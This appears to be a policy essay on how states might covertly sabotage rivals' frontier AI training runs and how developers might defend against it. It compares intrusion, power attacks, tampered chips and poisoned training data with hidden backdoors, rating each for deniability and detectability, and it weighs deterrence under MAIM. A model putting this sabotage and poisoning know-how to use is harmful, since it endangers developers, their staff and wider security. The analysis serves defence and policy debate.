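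A developer whose pre-training is set back can still improve its existing models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model's pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises on problems. According to the figures he published, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. The test conditions varied, so the smaller differences may mean little.

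Pre-training progress has also sped up more than capability has. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Researchers disagree about why measures of what the models can do have not sped up as much. Until they know, a rival cannot safely assume that setting pre-training back by a month would set capability back by a month.

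Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that rate, would finish 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Anthropic does not say how many accelerators it uses, so its runs may take longer. Still, a run of this size is easier to repeat or move than one that fills the largest site for months.

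Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says computing power is still an important basis of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Researchers need it to test the algorithms that reduce how much computing the final run takes. A saboteur who wanted a long delay would therefore have to hold up those experiments as well as the run.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

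The closest recent measure of how far a halt in training sets a developer back is a voluntary pause at Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

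*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a very different estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. When the group put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues suspect the true figure is slightly higher.

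Their model simulates a feedback loop in which people, AI systems and computing are used to find better algorithms. Better algorithms and more computing produce more capable AI, which then does a larger share of the research. A pause in pre-training postpones one new model, but the two-to-three-day figure assumes that research continues during the pause.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both may be right. A company that releases its model six weeks late can lose customers and its place among competitors, even if the whole field reaches a later, more dangerous level of capability on almost the same date. A state that wants to embarrass a rival's leading company would care about delaying the release, while a state that fears superintelligence would care about delaying the whole field.

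Anthropic's case did not cleanly test either. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, while the modelled figure covers only the pause in pre-training. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached the point in its cycle where it would have used its computing for post-training anyway. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks of pre-training to the pause.

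The same group's work shows that other kinds of interruption cause much longer delays. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect of such waits, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to extend the estimate to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a limit on the share of computing that companies devote to making AI more capable.

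| Interruption | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait with every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait with every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait with every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing | "Intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress | About a year |

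These numbers all come from one small group of forecasters and their model, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland describes his estimates for the waiting periods as medians of wide distributions. The ranking is more credible than the exact figures. A 14-day wait delays progress more than a single six-week pause because it recurs with every model and slows the research itself.

### How a hostile disruption would differ

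Anthropic's pause disrupted its work about as little as a six-week halt can. The company chose the date, so it lost no half-finished work, and it could still use its accelerators for something else. A saboteur would strike without warning, probably in the middle of a run, and might also disable the accelerators. It could then attack again.

Repeated attacks on pre-training alone would still cause little delay if the model is roughly right. Four six-week halts, almost six months of lost pre-training, would postpone dangerous capabilities by 8–12 days if their effects simply added up. The delay would probably be somewhat longer, because a developer with no new base model for half a year would gradually run out of ways to improve the old one. Nobody seems to have modelled this case.

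Attacks that stopped the research would be far more damaging, and Larsen and Dean's estimate suggests roughly how large they would have to be. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing to making AI more capable. Limiting that share to 15% would cut this computing by about three-quarters. To cause the same one-year delay, a saboteur would have to keep a similar share of research computing out of use at all the leading companies, month after month. The longest covert campaigns on record, such as the one against Iran, did not cause disruption on that scale.

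### The four methods compared

The delays below are delays to a single run. For the reasons already given, the delay to a rival's capabilities would usually be shorter.

| Method | Deniability | Detectability | Effectiveness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into the cluster | High for small faults, low if every checkpoint disappears | Crashes show within minutes but look accidental; quiet corruption may take hours to weeks to find | Usually days; weeks or months if damage goes unnoticed or checkpoints are lost | Good for accidental faults; no public case of a state doing it |
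| Power and cooling | High for one outage, lower for repeated ones or wrecked equipment | The outage is obvious at once; the cause can take months to establish | About a day if engineers can reverse it; months if equipment is ruined and there is no second site | Good for short outages; weak for lasting damage by hackers |
| Tampered chips | High at first, but the altered chip remains as evidence | A shutdown is obvious; a change to the design may never come to light | Usually days; months for a kill switch if the developer has no other hardware | Good for tampering with other equipment; none for sabotage of AI chips |
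| Corrupted training data | Very high on the public web, lower for purchased data | Tests reveal a general weakness but not its cause; a backdoor can stay hidden | Very small for small amounts; months if the developer discards the model | Good for backdoors; almost none for a general loss of ability |

The evidence is strongest for short delays. Engineers have measured how much time crashes waste, and investigators have timed blackouts, but the entries that mention months rest on worked examples, anonymous interviews or a victim's overreaction. This doesn't rule out long delays, since governments would keep a successful operation secret, but a planner who needs a delay of several months has little public evidence to rely on.

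The long delays also tend to cost the saboteur its cover, unless the damage stays hidden until the end of a run.

### Is delay enough to deter?

Critics and defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) disagree about whether sabotage that merely delays a project could deter a state from pursuing it. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that attacks would reliably succeed, because the victim could rebuild its data centres, move the training or spread it over many sites, and a determined military programme might go underground. They add that a state unsure of success cannot make a credible threat. Its intended victim might then deter the attack by making it harder or by threatening to retaliate.

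In an essay for MIRI that represents his own views and not necessarily the institute's, David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three are much like those of Barnett and Scher: a clear red line, the ability to carry out the threat and the will to do so. The other four are that the threatened state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line, that its rival can see when it crosses, that the threatened cost outweighs the expected gain, and that the threatened state responds to costs and benefits.

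The amount of delay affects both whether a state can carry out its threat and whether doing so is worthwhile. Abecassis argues that developers track a model's performance closely enough to notice interference before training ends and can then return to an earlier saved version. The hardware is also spread across different sites and run by different companies, so an attack is unlikely to reach all of it before somebody switches the machines off. He concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project but not prevent it.

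He also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides slow down but carry on. He has not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development. He admits the sample is small. A game also reflects what its designers and players already believe about sabotage. The games are a useful check on whether the idea is coherent, but poor evidence of how long a real delay would last.

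Making a state lose more than it gains by continuing its project is harder still. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which stops its own project bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose project a rival destroys. Since the state loses the programme either way, it might as well continue.

Suppose a successful AI project is worth 100 times what a state would lose if the project were sabotaged. If sabotage works with probability *q*, attempting the project is a bad bet only when *q* × 1 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 100, which requires *q* to be above 99%. This assumes that successful sabotage ends the project for good. If it only causes a delay, the state can still succeed after training resumes. Abecassis concedes that a cautious government might not gamble on such odds, because its leaders may fear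 losing a huge investment more than this calculation assumes. But he thinks a threat strong enough to deter reliably would probably have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, with a much higher risk of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state determined to build it would have to divert substantial resources from research to protecting its project. If it did so and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures. They also think AI is unusually exposed at present, because security at most laboratories is lax, the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and powerful states could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years.

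They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. In their view, a state disrupts a rival's project because the project is dangerous, not in response to an attack, so the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

This answers the objection that a saboteur must be identifiable, but it makes the length of the delay more important, because a threat to stop a project is only as credible as the ability to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how long covert sabotage would hold up a frontier model, and if a state blocked hardware supplies, the victim would notice and could usually trace it. Their argument about the burden of protection is stronger, because a developer that slows down for fear of sabotage loses time without its rival having to risk anything.

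### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has also put numbers on the wider argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He starts from his 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened as well, he gives 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives

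0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25%.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But his second step already includes a delay of that length, so the first two figures alone imply a 42% chance of one. The 25% also requires that Washington gives way. The result is sensitive to his guesses. If each were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39%.

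The estimate is even less informative about covert sabotage, because Delaney also counts much more violent acts. His list escalates from cyberattacks on training runs and unattributed damage to data centres, through the assassination of AI researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear weapons, including detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before, but he does not divide the 60% among them. Someone who thinks hackers could never cause a six-month delay could still accept his figure if they expected China to turn to missiles eventually.

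### When a few weeks would matter

A short delay matters most when rivals are nearly level. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week halt to all American progress would remove an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept advancing at the American pace. A halt at one company would remove less of the lead, and might mainly benefit another American company only a few weeks behind.

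Rapid AI-driven research would make a short delay more valuable to a saboteur. If AI made research ten times as fast, a one-week halt would prevent as much progress as a ten-week halt does today. AI systems would also do much of the research, and unlike human researchers, they cannot work when the cluster is down. An outage that now mostly inconveniences the training team could then stop research across the whole laboratory, at least until the AI systems were running on other computers.

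To overtake its rival, the saboteur would still need to be advancing quickly. Suppose it has no comparable AI and advances at today's pace, while its rival moves ten times as fast. A one-week halt would deny the rival ten weeks' worth of progress at today's pace, but the saboteur would gain only one week's worth, and the gap would start widening again as soon as the rival resumed. The saboteur could postpone its defeat this way but not catch up. If both sides had automated their research and the saboteur were only a few days behind, the same halt could put it ahead.

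Such a period may be close. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027 and, if nobody slows development, suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence. A state that started preparing an operation like Stuxnet now might not be ready in time. It would also struggle to time the sabotage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. An outsider would need a spy to see it, and METR itself reports significant uncertainty about what it means.

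Even a two-week delay could be valuable if it came at the right moment, since some states might need time to finish a negotiation or get through a military crisis. For a government that hopes to prevent superintelligence altogether, a delay is useful only if it leads to something lasting. Larsen and Dean say of their own proposal that a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up a more durable regime. A state that used sabotage to gain time for an agreement would damage the trust it needed to reach one.

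### Delay through suspicion

A victim that fears sabotage may lose more time to its own precautions than to the attack. The modelled waiting periods give a rough estimate of this loss, because the modelled delay doesn't depend on why researchers are waiting. If a developer inspected every new model for 14 days before letting its researchers use it, it might reach superintelligence about five weeks later. If each inspection took 60 days, the delay would be about four months. Few of the attacks in the comparison table would cause that much delay without becoming obvious.

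These figures assume that the developer waits every time. In a close race, it might shorten the inspections or let researchers use the model under supervision while other staff examine it. If governments adopted the waiting periods Amodei proposes, the developer could search for tampering during them without adding any delay.

Retraining would be a greater burden. On the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators, repeating a run of 10²⁶ operations would take another 29 days, plus time for post-training. It would also occupy machines that the developer wanted for its next model. The developer might well abandon the suspect model, clean its data and systems, and work on the next model instead. It would then lose the use of the suspect model, but some of the time spent building it would not be wasted.

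A saboteur might not need to tamper with anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had, and that the doubt might keep the United States from trusting its own AI with sensitive work. That would hold back military use more than development, but it might be enough for a state worried about American weapons.

Anthropic put off pre-training for six weeks as a precaution, partly to protect its weights better, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. By comparison, an intruder who doubled the number of faults throughout Llama 3's training would have delayed that run by less than a week.

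## Do defences against theft also stop sabotage?

A developer that guards its weights well also blocks some sabotage, because thieves and saboteurs often have to break into the same systems. But a thief must get something out, while a saboteur only has to damage what is there and can sometimes do so without entering the developer's network. Defences therefore fall into three groups:

| Defence | Hinders | Reason |
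|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Theft only | A thief has to move a huge file out of the site; a saboteur doesn't |
| Encryption of stored weights | Theft only | A stolen file is useless without its key, but an intruder can still delete it |
| Access control | Both | Fewer people and programs can reach the weights, whether to copy or to change them |
| Insider programmes | Both | An employee with access could do either |
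| Isolated networks | Both | Remote hackers cannot copy from machines they cannot reach, or disrupt them |
| Code review | Both | A planted change could leak the weights or spoil the training |
| Offline checkpoints | Sabotage only | The developer can restart after losing its other copies |
| Repeated computation | Sabotage only | It exposes wrong results, but copying a model changes no results |
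| Data provenance | Sabotage only | It helps to find bad data, but does not protect the finished model |
| Spare sites and parts | Sabotage only | Training can resume after damage, but a theft damages nothing |

Limits on outgoing data help prevent theft because model weights are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and it is hard to move them out unnoticed. At two bytes each, two trillion weights fill four terabytes. If the site's hardware let out no more than one megabyte per second, a thief would need at least 46 days to copy them. These limits would not stop a saboteur from sending in an instruction to delete the weights, because that instruction is tiny and the limits apply only to outgoing data.

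Encryption can give a saboteur an extra target, the decryption key. If an intruder destroys the only key to a checkpoint, the developer loses the checkpoint too.

Isolating a cluster from outside networks hinders both thieves and saboteurs, but only those who attack through the network. Saboteurs could still disrupt the cluster's electricity supply or corrupt data before staff load it.

Preventing theft and preventing sabotage conflict most directly over checkpoints. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of stealing any one copy in a given year and a 10% chance of destroying it, and that the developer guards each copy separately. With *n* copies, the chance that the state steals at least one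 is 1 − 0.98^*n*, and the chance that it destroys them all is 0.1^*n*. Going from one copy to three raises the risk of theft from 2% to almost 6%, but cuts the risk of losing every copy from 10% to 0.1%. The developer can avoid most of this trade-off by encrypting the extra copies, keeping them offline and storing spare keys elsewhere.

Spreading a run over several sites makes it less dependent on any one building, but the long-distance links between the sites give attackers more places to intercept data.

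Many defences that protect against sabotage but not theft pay for themselves, because they also limit losses when chips break or power fails. Developers have less commercial reason to protect their recovery systems from an intruder with administrator access. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, recommends that operators of critical infrastructure design their systems to limit the damage from an attack even if the attacker gets in. For a training run, that would mean keeping at least one checkpoint that nobody can alter over the network.

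### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known guide to protecting weights, draws on interviews with 32 experts. It identifies 38 methods of attack and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure | Would it also hinder sabotage? |
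|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login | Yes |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypting weights in transit | Hardly |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Regular comparison of systems with a trusted configuration | Yes |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data | No |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | One-way data links, from a later RAND design | It depends on the direction |

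A link that carries data only into a site stops weights from leaving but could admit poisoned data. Reversing the link would keep hostile commands out, but the weights could then leak.

A state that decided to sabotage a frontier run would probably make it a top priority, so a developer would need Level 5 protection under RAND's guide. But even at Level 5, the guide covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It calls integrity and availability important but leaves them out, and it omits the poisoning of training data because thieves are unlikely to need it. Some of its measures also help against sabotage, such as backup tools at Level 1 and checks on all suppliers, including those of air conditioners, at Level 3. Still, a developer could meet the guide's standard in full and lose months because a saboteur wrecked an electrical transformer.

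The omission is reasonable in a guide to protecting weights, but it is a problem when a developer or government treats the levels as a measure of overall security. Banerjee and Aarne complain that there is no equivalent framework for integrity that sets out the threats, defines levels and gives concrete advice. RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model, with five more levels and 44 ways to attack, but the extension, like the original, is about preventing theft.

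### The 2026 proposals

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) deals with sabotage much more directly than RAND's guide does, covering poisoned data, silent data corruption, tampered firmware and malicious insiders. It is a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which invited comments on it from July to September 2026.

To protect integrity, they recommend hardware that verifies software before running it, detailed records of who used or changed data and models, and human approval of critical steps such as deploying a new model. To protect availability, they recommend redundant hardware, checkpoints and dynamic replay, which repeats only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed. However, they present these recovery methods as remedies for glitches and broken parts, and do not discuss an intruder who attacks the recovery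 system itself.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. These include most of the places where a saboteur could act without breaking into the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson mention attacks on power and cooling only to say that the separate project will deal with them.

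RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a Level 5 site for running finished models. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts, connects them by one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. It aims to protect confidentiality and integrity, so it should stop an attacker from altering a model as well as copying it, but its stated aims don't include availability.

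RAND believes that developers could build such sites now with proven technology. But the design doesn't cover training, and it would be hard to adapt because it relies on fixed software and limited connections. ByteDance's engineers, by contrast, greatly improved their training software during long runs. The site also could not repair a model corrupted earlier, so a backdoor planted through the training data would remain.

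The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used security standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training and do too little to protect checkpoints from tampering. It listed the sabotage and poisoning of training runs among the main threats. It recommended treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and preparing separate plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated data.

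The think tank notes that responding to an intrusion can reduce availability. Network monitoring that works in an office may not keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster, and every hour engineers spend removing an intruder is an hour of lost computing. Shutting down for a week to clean the machines would delay a run by more than most of the faults a saboteur could quietly cause. The think tank considers only sites where one company owns everything and trains its own models, so it does not settle who should protect what when a developer rents its cluster.

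Barnett and Scher list security for weights, security for algorithmic secrets and security against sabotage as separate open questions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts and industry leaders to rank what the field should do. They ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as most important, and it was the only one of the ten most important priorities whose description mentioned sabotage. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but the company could not sell a national deterrence strategy.

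### Does protecting the weights invite sabotage?

If a rival can no longer steal a model, it might sabotage the next one instead. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found a similar shift after American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, when hijackings fell and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. There is no comparable record for AI, so the claim that rivals would turn to sabotage has to rest on reasoning about their behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, as of December 2025, there had been no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights, and there is no public case of a state sabotaging a frontier run either.

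Theft protection will push a rival towards sabotage only if sabotage has become easier than theft against the same developer and the rival thinks that delaying the developer is worth the risk.

An invented example shows how the choice of defences matters. Suppose that a rival is 12 months behind and that theft would close the whole gap. Successful sabotage would delay the leader by one month while the rival kept advancing at full speed, which is generous to the saboteur. Without special defences, theft succeeds half the time, sabotage from inside the cluster 60% of the time, and sabotage from outside 30% of the time. Limits on outgoing data then cut the chance of theft to 4%. Adding strict access control and isolated networks reduces it to 1%, and the chance of sabotage from inside to 10%. Multiplying each chance by the gain gives the average number of months by which the rival closes the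 gap:

| Defences | Theft | Sabotage from inside | Sabotage from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Limits on outgoing data | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Those limits, access control and isolation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With only the limits on outgoing data in place, sabotage from inside becomes the rival's best choice, so the claim holds. Once the developer adds defences that hinder both kinds of attack, sabotage from outside becomes the best choice, but the rival's best result falls from six months to about a week and a half. If the rival counted the risk of exposure as a loss of half a month, it would no longer have reason to attempt any of the three attacks. A developer is usually better off when its defences drive a rival from theft to sabotage.

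Sabotage from outside remains possible because several methods do not depend on access to the developer's own network:

- **Power and water.** Hackers can break into a utility that serves the site, however well the developer protects its weights.
- **Hardware before delivery.** A state can tamper with equipment at a factory or in transit. IAPS includes cables, cooling equipment and power systems as well as chips.
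- **The public web.** Anyone can post bad data for developers to collect.
- **Parts and permits.** A supplier can deliver transformers late, and a rival could stir up local opposition, as Clancy and Naugle suggest.

These methods can be easier than stealing weights from a Level 5 site, which is enough to meet the first condition. But apart from destroying equipment, each method causes only a short delay, takes years to prepare, or mainly delays future sites.

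Whether the delay is worth the risk depends on what the rival fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments might become extremely concerned about an American lead even if nobody can tell whether it would bring lasting dominance. They would most fear that the United States would use its lead to threaten their country's survival. Better protection of model weights could increase that fear. A short Effective Altruism Forum post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that losing the race is more bearable for a state that expects to steal the winner's model soon afterwards. If it can no longer steal the model, it has more reason to race, and presumably also to slow its rival down. The post presents the effect on racing as plausible rather than likely.

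A government that fears an uncontrollable AI system would want to stop the project even if the weights were easy to steal, so protecting them would not be to blame if it attacked. The claim that blocking theft encourages sabotage applies mainly to a state that wants to catch up, and such a state gains least from a short delay.

### Protecting what the developer does not control

A developer cannot secure a public grid or inspect every factory that supplies its equipment. IAPS also expects private companies to spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a breach would fall on their country or their competitors. It recommends a security standard for AI data centres, a map of the parts that come from China and a gradual move to other suppliers. It adds that security features are cheaper to include in a new building than to install later.

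The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure. Designation would not physically strengthen electrical transformers, but the group also proposes better information sharing and more research on protecting infrastructure. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, comparing laboratories that work towards AGI to "private nuclear facilities" and arguing that companies should not have to defend themselves alone against a determined state.

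Help such as warnings from intelligence agencies could hinder both thieves and saboteurs. For instance, a warning that hackers have entered a utility is useful even before anyone knows what the hackers want.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, advise states to avoid protecting their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A state can wait if it is confident that it could stop a dangerous project later, but it may decide to attack while it still can if it sees its rival moving everything underground. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models.

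Better defences could push a state from covert methods to open violence, which is a more serious concern than a shift from theft to sabotage. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who defends MAIM, proposes that states agree to keep their computing centralised, disclose how they use it and leave some of it unprotected. The commenter also says a state could threaten to attack a rival's large underground data centre before it is finished.

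"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, also calls for keeping weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Its approach would keep the defences that hinder only theft and give up some of those that hinder only sabotage. But access control and insider programmes hinder both, so a developer cannot relax them for a rival state's saboteurs without also making things easier for thieves, criminals and disgruntled employees. A company whose hardware fails every day would also not give up the checkpoints it uses to recover, just to reassure a foreign government. In practice, staying vulnerable to sabotage could only mean forgoing bunkers, widely scattered sites and large reserves of equipment.

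*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms may eventually let a project survive any damage its rivals can do. It also argues that both deterrence and an unrestrained race risk escalation.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States could make its projects harder to sabotage, hide their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this is risky, but say it would keep a decisive American victory possible. They think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

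MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial, which means making an attack likely to fail, more stable than threatening punishment. Offline checkpoints and repeated computation are forms of denial. They work even if nobody can identify the attacker, and they threaten no one. Massive retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked, which covert sabotage makes difficult. Secrecy may be the most dangerous part of their policy, because a rival that cannot see how far a project has progressed is more likely to assume the worst.

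Even if a developer blocked covert sabotage, the largest data centres would remain exposed to missiles and drones, so a rival could still stop a project that seriously frightened it. Without covert options, though, the rival might turn to violence sooner. Inspections could do more than weak security to prevent that, because they would show the rival what the developer was doing without giving anyone a way to interfere.
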